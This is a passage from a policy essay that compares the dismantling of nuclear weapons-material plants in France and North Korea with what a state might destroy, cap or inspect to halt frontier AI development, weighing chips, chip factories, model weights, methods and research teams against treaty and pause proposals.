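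The end of the INF Treaty is a useful test because the treaty also required physical destruction. The two sides had eliminated 2,692 missiles by 1991, and those missiles did not come back when the treaty ended in 2019. But on 18 August, sixteen days after it ended, the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile with a range the treaty had banned. It could do so quickly because it already had a similar missile for ships, which the treaty had always allowed. Civil enrichment gives France a similar way to make up for the loss of Pierrelatte, though a slower one.

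Russia withdrew its ratification of the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in November 2023, twenty-three years after ratifying it. President Putin said the decision matched the position of the United States, which has signed the treaty but never ratified it. The treaty had not entered into force, because all 44 named states must ratify it first, so Russia had no notice period to observe. Russia remained a signatory and said it would not test unless the United States did. It still had its Arctic test site at Novaya Zemlya.

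France has both ratified the test ban and dismantled its Pacific test site. If a future parliament cancelled the ratification, France would still have to prepare a new site before it could test, which would take time and attract protests. France overstated the point in 2010 when it said that it therefore "cannot carry out further nuclear testing", since a state can always drill new shafts. But the comparison with Russia favours physical measures, because Russia needed only a vote and a signature to undo its legal commitment and would have had a site ready if it had then decided to test.

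However, these cases are a poor guide to how long treaties usually last. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years, and North Korea is still the only state to have left the NPT, which has 191 parties. By contrast, Mitterrand's moratorium on French nuclear testing lasted about three years. A treaty should be judged against what a state would have done without it, and one that holds for three decades has achieved a great deal even if it then fails.

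A treaty does not guarantee physical change, either. Cliff and colleagues found that no US-Russian treaty had required either country to dismantle a nuclear warhead. The 2002 Moscow Treaty limited deployed warheads but did not require the two countries to destroy any missiles or warheads, and it had no verification rules of its own. A cutoff treaty that likewise required no dismantling could leave every production plant intact and ready to restart the day a party withdrew.

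### The cooling tower at Yongbyon

North Korea's restart of its Yongbyon reactor is the best-known case of a state undoing a physical measure. Like G2 at Marcoule, it is a small plutonium reactor with a graphite core and carbon dioxide cooling. North Korea agreed to freeze it in 1994 in return for fuel oil and the promise of two modern power reactors. When the agreement broke down in late 2002, North Korea removed the IAEA's seals and expelled the inspectors, and it had restarted the reactor by February 2003.

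Because the restart had been so easy, the United States wanted the next agreement to include physical obstacles. North Korea shut the reactor down in July 2007 and accepted eleven steps to disable it, the reprocessing plant and the fuel factory. American negotiators hoped that reversing the steps would take about a year, and did not expect to make the closure permanent.

North Korea blew up the Yongbyon reactor's cooling tower on 27 June 2008, according to Satellite Imaging Corporation's *Satellite Map Yongbyon Nuclear Tower Destroyed*. The day before, it had handed over a declaration of its nuclear activities. In return, the United States lifted some trade restrictions and began a 45-day process to remove North Korea from its list of state sponsors of terrorism, according to World Nuclear News' *Yongbyon cooling tower demolished* (2008).

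That summer the two sides quarrelled over how to verify the declaration, and North Korea was still on the American terrorism list. In September its engineers put the disabled reprocessing equipment back within two to three weeks, which they could do because they had kept what they removed. Siegfried Hecker, an American nuclear scientist who had visited in February, reported that all the equipment was in storage and that every step taken so far was reversible. North Korea disabled the equipment again after the United States took it off the list in October, but it abandoned the talks in April 2009 and expelled the monitors. By then it had completed eight of the eleven steps.

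One unfinished step even helped North Korea obtain more plutonium. The plan required workers to move the used fuel from the reactor to a pool, making a restart harder because the reactor would need new fuel. After the talks collapsed, North Korea reprocessed that fuel.

The reactor stayed shut for another four years. In November 2010 Hecker judged that North Korea could resume plutonium production within about six months, and in April 2013 the government announced that it would. In June, 38 North's *Update on Yongbyon* (2013), a satellite image analysis by an American group that specialises in North Korea, reported that a new cooling system was almost finished. The reactor restarted in August, about five months after the announcement. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Monitoring Activity at Yongbyon Nuclear Site* supports that date with images showing water flowing out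 near the reactor from August 2013 onwards.

Engineers had not rebuilt the cooling tower. Carbon dioxide carries heat out of the reactor's core, and water then takes the heat from the gas. The tower used to cool this water for reuse. According to 38 North's *Nuclear Safety Problems at North Korea’s Yongbyon Nuclear Facility?* (2014), workers connected the pipes that had led to the tower to those of a new reactor next door, which drew its water from the river. The old reactor could then use river water too.

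The replacement cooling system was less reliable than the tower. Floods in July 2013 moved the river's main channel and buried the water intakes in sand, and in early 2014 operators seem to have shut the reactor down or reduced its power while they cleared the intakes. But the reactor could still produce plutonium, at up to about 6 kilograms a year by 38 North's estimate. The group's images from 2018 show further changes to the cooling system. In March 2026 the United States, Japan and South Korea, citing the IAEA, said that the reactor was still operating (*Trilateral Statement*, 2026, published by the Permanent Mission of Japan in Vienna).

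The cooling tower was the most visible part of the reactor and one of the easiest to replace. North Korea had helped to build a similar reactor in Syria that had no tower and took its cooling water from a pump house. By O'Sullivan's test, the tower was therefore not essential equipment. Destroying it left the graphite core and the reprocessing plant in place and brought the reactor no closer to practical irreversibility.

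Yongbyon is weak evidence against French-style dismantling, because North Korea stored what it removed, whereas the CEA crushed the barriers at Pierrelatte and sealed the rubble in concrete. Cliff and colleagues also defend the disablement at Yongbyon because it slowed the restart more than the earlier freeze had. The case does show that foreign governments need to ask what function a destroyed object served and whether anything else could serve it, two questions that a dramatic demolition can distract them from.

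North Korea also had a second route to a bomb, uranium enrichment. During the disablement, workers had removed furnaces and machine tools from the fuel factory. When Hecker returned in November 2010, his hosts showed him about 2,000 centrifuges in the factory's former fuel rod building. Disabling one part of the plutonium route had cleared space for enrichment. The Korea Times' *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete* (2026) reports that builders finished the outside of a further extension in October. The IAEA knows this from satellite images because it has had no inspectors in the country since 2009.

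### An agreed principle without an agreed meaning

Irreversibility entered nuclear diplomacy through talks between the United States and Russia. In 1994 the two governments set up a working group on "safeguards, transparency and irreversibility" to consider how to keep surplus weapons material from returning to warheads. The group applied the term to existing stocks, whereas France later used it mainly for production plants.

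The parties to the NPT adopted the principle of irreversibility in 2000. Ritchie notes that it was the fifth of thirteen practical steps towards disarmament and covered arms control and arms reductions as well as disarmament. In 2010 the parties went a little further and promised to respect irreversibility, verifiability and transparency when carrying out their treaty obligations. That wording supports France's critics more than France, because the three principles belong together and France had satisfied irreversibility much better than verifiability.

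Neither text defines the word. The review conferences of 2005, 2015 and 2022 discussed irreversibility but ended without agreement. According to Wilton Park (2023), a British conference centre for diplomats, the failed 2022 draft stated that "further work is required to ensure the irreversibility of nuclear disarmament". Britain and Norway sponsored four meetings at Wilton Park between 2022 and 2025 to develop the idea before the 2026 conference, which also ended without an agreed document. Wilton Park's *Irreversibility in nuclear disarmament 2025* (2025) describes irreversibility as the only one of the three principles that had remained underdeveloped.

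Most researchers no longer use "irreversibility" in its dictionary sense. Cliff and colleagues, writing for VERTIC, a London organisation that studies verification, proposed treating it as a scale of cost and difficulty. The scale runs from a state that has dismantled its warheads but kept everything else to one that has no means of making them. The Swiss government, which commissioned the study, wanted a definition that officials could use. With the scale, they can ask how much time and money France would need to make HEU again, rather than whether it ever could.

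The VERTIC study also distinguishes irreversibility from verification. A plant under inspection may still be easy to restart, and a state can permanently destroy a plant without letting anyone watch. Pierrelatte is close to a pure example of the second case.

Sceptics object to the word "irreversibility". New Paradigms Forum's *Critiquing the “Irreversibility” of Nuclear Disarmament* calls irreversibility in the strong sense "simply a fiction". VERTIC would agree, since it holds that any state with the will and resources can rearm. The disagreement is over whether something that is a matter of degree should be called irreversible. The objection has some force in the French case, where diplomats used "irreversible" without saying what reversal would require.

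From 2022 a group of institutions led by King's College London, including VERTIC and the University of York, studied the social and political side of irreversibility. Ritchie, who led York's part, argues that a nuclear weapons complex includes materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for, as well as buildings, and that people must maintain all of these. Governments must fund the complex, laboratories must recruit, and experienced staff must pass on unwritten know-how. If the connections between these parts fail, the complex breaks down and becomes steadily harder to rebuild, a process Ritchie calls "unmaking".

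The idea explains why two states with equally empty buildings could differ greatly in how easily they might resume their programmes. One might have lost its specialists, closed its weapons laboratories and come to regard nuclear weapons as a disgrace, while the other might still employ its specialists and honour their work. South Africa, which gave up its arsenal around 1990, moved some way towards the first condition.

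France is much closer to the second. It has removed the materials at Pierrelatte and most of those at Marcoule. But the CEA still designs warheads, civil companies still employ people who can enrich uranium and separate plutonium, and French presidents still describe nuclear deterrence as vital to the nation. In Ritchie's terms, France has unmade part of the equipment of its weapons complex but almost nothing else.

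Social and political change is harder to measure than crushed barriers, and it can also be reversed. Ritchie acknowledges that his account is partly speculative, because no established nuclear-armed state has disarmed. He therefore treats complete irreversibility as an ideal that states can approach but never reach.

Requiring more irreversibility can make agreement harder to reach. Cliff and colleagues discuss the writer Jonathan Schell's argument that states might give up nuclear weapons more readily if they kept the ability to rebuild them, because each would know it could respond if another cheated. Critics replied that a state could hide cheating behind the permitted preparations and that rivals might race to rearm in a crisis. The same dilemma would arise over a cutoff treaty. Requiring every party to crush its barriers would make the cutoff harder to reverse, but fewer states might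 join.

### Did France's example move anyone?

France hoped that other governments would follow its example. The clearest sign of its influence is in diplomatic texts. By France's account, the disarmament plan that the European Union adopted in December 2008 called for immediate negotiations on a cutoff treaty, an immediate moratorium on production, and the dismantling of production capacity by all states concerned. But France held the Union's presidency and had promoted the plan, so the text is better evidence of French diplomacy than of France's example persuading others.

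The demand also varied. Sixteen days after that account, France wrote that it and its European partners were urging states either to dismantle their plants or to convert them to making material for non-explosive use. Conversion would have suited Britain, the European Union's other nuclear-armed member at the time, which had used Capenhurst and Sellafield for civil work. The NPT review conference adopted a similar formula in May 2010, encouraging states to begin dismantling their weapons material plants or converting them to peaceful uses, but the text set no deadline and did not oblige anyone to act. France had probably helped to put that option on the agenda.

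France's example seems not to have persuaded non-nuclear states that dismantling is enough. Mayhew and colleagues surveyed and interviewed officials from fourteen of these states and three of the five nuclear-weapon states, asking what would give confidence that a state had destroyed or disabled its military enrichment and reprocessing plants and would not reverse the step. All the non-nuclear respondents wanted a legally binding treaty with verification, though a few would accept a political commitment or an unverified treaty for some other steps. One official described political declarations as "instantaneously reversible". Fourteen states are a small sample, and the question was not about France, but the respondents were the kind of audience France had invited to Pierrelatte.

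Several nuclear-armed states closed or demolished plants after 2008, though mostly for reasons that predated Sarkozy's invitation. Russia shut its last three plutonium production reactors, two at Seversk in April and June 2008 and one at Zheleznogorsk in April 2010. The third closed after the French visits, but Russia had agreed with the United States in 1994 to close such reactors and had kept these three running because they heated nearby cities. They closed when other sources of heat were available, partly at American expense.

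The United States had demolished all five diffusion buildings at Oak Ridge by 2016. The demolition was a clean-up of contaminated buildings, idle since the 1980s, and was already under discussion in 2003, when French engineers recommended their methods for it. If France influenced the Americans at all, it was more likely through engineering than through diplomacy. Britain also closed its plants for its own reasons.

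States that still wanted weapons material did not follow France's example. Pakistan started three more plutonium reactors at Khushab between about 2010 and 2015. India kept producing plutonium for weapons and expanding its enrichment capacity. China did not declare a moratorium, and North Korea restarted its reactor. There is no good evidence that any state gave up a production plant it still wanted because France had dismantled Pierrelatte and Marcoule.

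This is a demanding test, since France had not wanted to keep its own plants either. Other governments could learn from its example that dismantling was technically possible and roughly what it would cost, but Pakistan could not learn from it how to stop safely while India was still producing.

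## What would an AI equivalent dismantle?

A government that wanted to halt the most advanced AI development would face the same problem that India and Pakistan face over plutonium, because it could not be sure its rivals would stop too. Some researchers think governments should try anyway. They fear artificial superintelligence (ASI), which would be much more capable than people at every mental task, because nobody yet knows how to ensure it would do what its makers want.

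*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict AI training and research everywhere, perhaps for decades. The team, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that studies the risks of superintelligence, concedes that the political will does not yet exist, so it suggests approaching the treaty in stages. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, proposes pausing as soon as possible, partly to show China that the other side is serious, and then negotiating an international deal. He names the MIRI draft as one possible model.

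A country that paused AI development first would take a real risk. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. Britain and France risked much less in the 1990s because they already had enough material for their warheads. A country that halted AI development would also have to convince others that it had stopped. It could announce the halt, as Hurd did. To follow France's example, it would need an equivalent of Pierrelatte that it could destroy, so that resuming development would be slow and conspicuous.

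### How developers make an AI model

An AI model consists mainly of its weights, hundreds of billions or trillions of numbers that determine how it responds. Developers set these numbers by training the model. In pretraining, the longest stage for most models, the model learns to predict text by training on an enormous collection of it. In post-training, developers teach it to solve problems and follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Inference means running the finished model to answer questions or do work.

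Training and inference both need compute, the computing power that specialised chips in data centres supply. Engineers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic. They often count chips in units of the H100, an Nvidia chip that performs about 10¹⁵ such steps a second.

Algorithmic efficiency is how much capability developers get from a given amount of compute. It rises when they find better training methods or better data. Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, which passes on some of the stronger model's abilities without copying its weights.

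A halt would end the flow of new, more capable models. The stock is everything developers would still have on the day they stopped, including weights, chips, known methods and trained people.

### Four tests from the nuclear case

The dismantling of Pierrelatte was convincing, as far as it went, for reasons that suggest four questions about any AI equivalent:

- Is it dedicated to the forbidden purpose?
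- Does removing it stop the flow?
- What stock remains?
- Can outsiders see that it is gone?

The table puts these questions to Pierrelatte's barriers and to five things that a state might give up to halt AI development.

| Candidate | Dedicated? | Stops the flow? | What remains | Visible to outsiders? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pierrelatte's barriers | Yes | Yes, at that plant | Tonnes of HEU | Partly |
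| AI chips and data centres | No | Only if nearly all go and nobody supplies more | Weights, methods, people | Large sites only |
| Chip factories and their machines | No | After some years | Chips already sold | Yes |
| Model weights | No | No | Copies | No |
| Training methods | Partly | No | Everything published or remembered | No |
| Research teams | Largely | Slows it | Skills, and models that do research | Partly |

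### AI chips and data centres

Chips are the most obvious target, because they are expensive, hard to make, and needed by the thous, to train a leading model. But they also run models for customers. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the world's AI computing power is the equivalent of about 20 million H100s, and that the companies building the most advanced models do not use most of it. If a state scrapped its AI chips, much of the harm would therefore fall on people who were not trying to build superintelligence. Britain had a similar difficulty with Calder Hall and Sellafield, which did both civil and military work.

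The MIRI draft would keep the chips. Within 120 days, each state would have to place every cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, in a site it had declared to inspectors. Large data centres could stay where they were and remain privately owned. Inspectors would then check that the chips were running existing models (inference) and not training new ones. Training with 2025 methods needs much faster connections between chips than inference does, so slow cables could limit a data centre to inference. If inspectors could not tell what some chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

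Scher and colleagues at MIRI considered destroying the chips. They accept that a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if it lost both its chips and the industry behind them, which would give others time to intervene. Mayhew and colleagues thought that destroying military nuclear plants would delay a state by about five years. If the chips were kept, a state that broke the agreement might build ASI quickly. But Scher and colleagues believe that inspectors could track chips and check their use, so they doubt that a longer warning is worth losing every service the agreement would permit. Their choice is closer to Britain's decision in 1998 to put working plants under inspection than to France's decision to dismantle its plants.

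Chips also have short working lives, typically a few years. A stock of chips therefore shrinks unless its owners replenish it, which makes it more like tritium than plutonium. Owners who could not buy new chips would probably run old ones for longer, but not indefinitely.

Outsiders could find chips more easily at larger sites. A data centre with more than 100,000 H100s is hard to hide because, like a diffusion plant, it is large and uses a lot of electricity. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably also find sites with about 10,000. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect searches to become quite difficult below 100. Outsiders could therefore still suspect a government that had scrapped its large data centres of keeping small ones, and touring the empty buildings would not rule this out.

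Inspectors could at least confirm the destruction of chips they knew about. Under the MIRI draft, even a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction, and its owner may not salvage parts from it without permission. These rules are stricter than anything France accepted at Pierrelatte.

### Chip factories and lithography machines

A state that scraps its AI chips can buy more as long as factories still make them. The supply chain depends on unusually few companies. Scher and colleagues report that TSMC, a Taiwanese company, makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and that probably only two or three factories can run the process behind most AI chips. These factories print circuits with extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. Two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips need.

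A lithography machine is probably the nearest thing in the AI industry to a diffusion barrier, since it is very hard to make and advanced chip production depends on it. Inspectors could also confirm its destruction fairly easily, because each machine is large and only one company could have made it. Destroying these machines would prevent developers from replacing their chips with equally advanced ones, though they could continue AI development with the chips they had.

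The comparison fails because the manufacturing processes that produce AI chips also produce smartphone chips. A state that destroyed its chipmaking machines would therefore lose far more than France lost at Pierrelatte. Inspectors can tell an AI chip from a phone chip by features such as its large memory, so limiting what a factory makes is more practical than demolishing it.

Ownership is another obstacle to a halt that begins with one country. France owned the plant it dismantled, but American AI companies depend largely on factories in Taiwan and machines from the Dutch company ASML. The United States could stop buying chips, but it could not dismantle most of the plants that supply it. Destroying the machines in one country would also not meet O'Sullivan's description of a plant that cannot return, because ASML could still sell replacements.

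The MIRI draft would put the factories under inspection and stop AI chip production wherever inspection was impossible. The United States and China, as the first members of the governing council, could also cap the world's annual output. Members could usually buy chips from each other, but selling chip-making machines would need the whole council's agreement. Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join, build a chip industry and then leave. A factory would keep producing chips for years, whereas a stock of chips soon ages.

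They would consider a ban on all new AI chips if smuggling proved impossible to control. They also note that China is developing its own chip supply chain. The more countries that can make advanced chips, the less any one of them can achieve by giving up its factories.

### Model weights

Deleting a model's weights would be the most literal way to give up the model, but outsiders could not confirm that every copy was gone. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Copying the weights also leaves the original unchanged, whereas theft of uranium or plutonium leaves a shortage in a plant's accounts.

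Deleting a model would be pointless if its weights had already been published. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and had published the weights of many of them. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using these models. They would try to prevent major improvements by banning the use of more than 10²³ FLOP to train an older model further.

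That limit would be hard to enforce. By their own figures, 16 H100s can perform 10²² FLOP in 7.3 days, so an owner with a cluster just small enough to escape inspection could exceed the limit of 10²³ FLOP in under three months.

Further training matters because, unlike stored plutonium, existing models can be made more powerful. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives an example from Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet performed almost identically on the standard measure of pretraining, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of capabilities. Reinforcement learning can produce such gains without better pretraining.

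If other developers have used distillation to train their own models on a strong model's outputs, deleting the original does not remove the abilities those models gained. The same model can also both serve customers and help with banned research, so its weights are not dedicated to a forbidden purpose.

### Training methods

Nobody can destroy a method that researchers have published or remember, so a government can only try to prevent new ones. The MIRI draft would ban research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, and research into better AI chips. It would also ban research into training methods that could use many small, scattered clusters instead of one large data centre. Research on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal.

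Without such a ban, a cap on training would soon become ineffective. The draft forbids any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. According to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology site IT之家, Anthropic trained most of this year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That is up to a hundred times the proposed limit, but as training becomes more efficient, developers could train comparable models within it.

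Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the factor at about six. The compute needed would fall a hundredfold in about 4.2 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 3) at the slower rate and 2.6 years at the faster one. After that, a legal training run of 10²⁴ FLOP could produce a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today.

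Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the invention of the transformer, the design behind most current language models, cut the compute required about sevenfold. That is nearly two years of progress at the average rate they use. Inspectors might get little warning of another such invention.

To enforce the research ban, inspectors would read the code and data for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, and approve the run only if it used methods on an agreed list. A new method in the code would suggest that somebody had done forbidden research. Smaller runs would need no approval.

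Companies and governments would resist showing outsiders their best methods, because an inspector who understands a method can pass it on. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for example, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic let METR publish its main conclusions but removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR was free to say which conclusions depended on that evidence.

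An AI company that hides its methods can still use them. The CEA was just as secretive at Pierrelatte, but the plant could no longer run after it was dismantled.

### Research teams

A government could also disband the teams that develop advanced AI. These are fairly small. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and they cite a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, while millions have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

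The MIRI draft would let American and Chinese officials interview researchers who had worked on banned subjects and track their employment. Auditors could be stationed in organisations that had done such work. Governments could offer researchers something in return, as several did in 1994 when they set up the International Science and Technology Center to give former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work, so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere.

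Dispersing the teams would gradually weaken a country's ability to develop AI and so, in Ritchie's terms, begin to unmake the programme. But researchers would keep their skills for years, and many could do permitted work on similar systems. Outsiders could check that a company had closed a laboratory more easily than they could track what its former staff were doing. Monitoring those people would also restrict their freedom, and Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is controversial and normally a bad idea.

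A newer difficulty is that AI now does some of the research. Anthropic says in *When AI builds itself* that it delegates a growing share of AI development to its own systems. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, reports that METR attributed 80% of the past year's acceleration in Anthropic's research to AI. He puts the share below half, because the company would also have given its researchers more compute. Even on his estimate, dismissing the human researchers would leave models that could do part of their work.

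This weakens an assumption in the MIRI draft, which held in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough to bring superintelligence much closer through their own work. On that assumption, inspectors could concentrate on preventing new training and pay less attention to what existing models did. If models now contribute substantially to AI research, inspectors would have to check inference too. Scher and colleagues expected that to require more invasive measures and were unsure how difficult it would be.

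### What would be destroyed, capped or monitored?

The MIRI draft does not require states to destroy any working chips or factories. Like milder proposals, it relies on limits and disclosure. The table compares four approaches.

| Approach | Destroys | Caps | Monitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues' treaty | Nothing by default | Training runs, research and possibly chip output | Chips, factories and researchers |
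| Limits on research compute | Nothing | Compute a company spends on improving AI | Records of what its chips do |
| Limits based on pretraining | Nothing | How well models perform in pretraining | Companies' own measurements |
| Waiting periods | Nothing | How soon a new model can help to build the next | Depends on the law or the company |

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit research by giving the chips other work. In their illustration, a company that uses 66% of its compute to make AI more capable cuts that share to 20% and uses 51% to serve customers. It would publish this breakdown regularly, perhaps every two weeks, and an outside auditor would check it against detailed logs. They think a basic version would be open to cheating, but that extra checks could keep the error to about 6%.

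This is the AI counterpart of converting a military plant to civil use. It preserves the value of the chips, but it is much easier to reverse than converting an enrichment plant, because a company could return its chips to research by running different software on them.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company publish how it allocates its compute and let independent evaluators monitor the figures. That would make a change of use more visible, although publishing the figures would not by itself set any limit.

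OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Companies would agree not to pass a given level until they were better at understanding and monitoring AI. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the exchange of data but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. According to Radar Digital, he warns that a limit on pretraining alone could push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own risks. Similarly, North Korea could turn to enrichment after disabling its plutonium plants.

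Arms control does offer precedents for destruction. Scher and colleagues point out that states declared 97 production plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention and have verifiably destroyed most of them. But those plants had made weapons, and nobody relied on them for everyday services. The stronger objection to destroying chips is that people have many legitimate uses for them.

### If a state scrapped 90% of its chips

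Suppose a state has AI chips equal to one million H100s, a twentieth of the world's total, and destroys 90% of them in front of foreign inspectors. This would be a far greater sacrifice than France made, and it would look impressive. How long would the destruction delay the state's AI development?

The state needs a tenfold gain in efficiency to make up for the lost chips. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, that takes ln 10 ÷ ln 6, or about 1.3 years. The state could then use its remaining 100,000 H100s to train a model as capable as any it could have trained with the full million on the day it destroyed the other 900,000. If efficiency rises threefold a year, recovery would take about 2.1 years.

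This calculation assumes that the state's researchers would keep finding better methods at the old rate. They probably could not, because they need chips to test their ideas. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, credits algorithms with much of the recent improvement in AI, but IT之家 reports that he still considers compute an important foundation for AI research.

Tadepalli roughly estimates the effect with a formula from the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. It makes the pace of software progress proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If labour stays the same and compute falls to a tenth, the pace falls to 0.1^0.45, or about 35% of what it was. The time to recover then rises from 1.3 years to about 3.6.

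The delay would be even longer if AI did most of the research, because the AI researchers would also need chips. In the extreme case, labour also falls to a tenth, so progress slows to a tenth of its former pace. The table gives the recovery time in years under each assumption.

| Effect on research | Efficiency normally rises sixfold a year | Efficiency normally rises threefold a year |
|---|---|---|
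| No slowdown | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Research compute falls by 90% | 3.6 | 5.9 |
| Research compute and labour both fall by 90% | 12.9 | 21.0 |

The bottom row is an upper bound, because human researchers would remain and the surviving AI researchers would become more efficient. The formula is also a simple model that nobody has tested on a cut of this size. The range still matters, because scrapping chips might delay a state by little more than a year, or by about as long as Mayhew and colleagues think destroying military nuclear plants would.

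Some methods also work less well with less compute. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, explains that many improvements help little in small training runs and much more in large ones. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites experiments in which the transformer made training about 6 times as efficient as an older design did at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 28 times as efficient at 10¹⁷. On that trend, a tenfold cut in compute would roughly halve the gain. Those runs were tiny by current standards, so the effect may differ for a leading model, but it would tend to lengthen the recovery.

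Other countries could shorten the recovery time. If foreign researchers continued to publish better methods, the state could adopt them without doing the experiments itself. It could also distil foreign models, unless their owners prevented it. The shortest recovery times are therefore most plausible for a state that halts alone. That state would still fall behind, because its rivals would have the same new methods and all their chips. A country that scrapped its chips would therefore lose much of its competitive position without keeping its AI below any fixed level of danger for long.

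The remaining chips would be a problem even without further progress. At the speeds Scher and colleagues assume, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 1.17 million H100-days, so the state's surviving 100,000 H100s could complete it in 12 days. To be physically unable to exceed the draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in 100 days, the state could keep no more than about 117 H100s, which would mean destroying 99.99% of its stock. A partial cut therefore has to come with inspection of the remaining chips.

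Inspection may be getting harder as well. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, argued that the training figures Anthropic disclosed in December 2026 were bad news for any agreement that relies on checking compute. If leading models need fewer chips than people thought, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that this depends on how much compute the most dangerous abilities require, and that Anthropic's strongest models may well have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP. The objection is sound in principle, but the company's figures cover only most of its 2026 models, so they cannot show how close unmonitored clusters are to becoming dangerous.

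McCandlish concludes from the same figures that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP could miss some capable models, and he says Anthropic has recommended 10²⁵ since June. Developers above that threshold would face regulation, not a ban.

### A delay that dismantles nothing

In November 2026 Anthropic announced a much more limited pause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), said that the company had decided to require better security and alignment (making a model behave as its developers intend) before training its next generation of models. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes in full the passage in which he said that Anthropic had therefore delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the decision.

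Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", because he believes that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that developers can make it safe. He favours slowing down instead, with help from legislation and some coordination with China. His company would lose a great deal from a halt, but that does not refute his point about authoritarian states. Lifland replies that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so he thinks an international agreement is probably necessary.

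The delay is closer to Hurd's announcement than to Chirac's closure of the plants. Anthropic stopped one activity for a limited time, kept its chips, weights, methods and staff, and continued its research. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, it rises by about 23% in six weeks, so the company may start the postponed training run with better methods than it would have had in November. This helps explain why, in the AI Futures Project's model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

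By the same forecasting model, a different promise by Anthropic matters more. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help develop the next one. If it kept to this throughout the period of rapid progress the forecasters expect, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and that of nearly all office work by about four. Amodei suggests that a law should set the waiting period at 60 to 90 days, which Lifland's group estimates would delay the automation of AI research by about two months.

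Outsiders have limited means of checking the training delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic might have finished pretraining some models and moved on to post-training, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that an insider would expose a false claim. Anthropic has one advantage over Britain, which offered no inspection when Hurd announced its halt in 1995. Independent evaluators with access similar to that of employees have begun working at the company, and they could probably find out whether a large pretraining run was under way. But they could not prevent Anthropic from starting one at any time.
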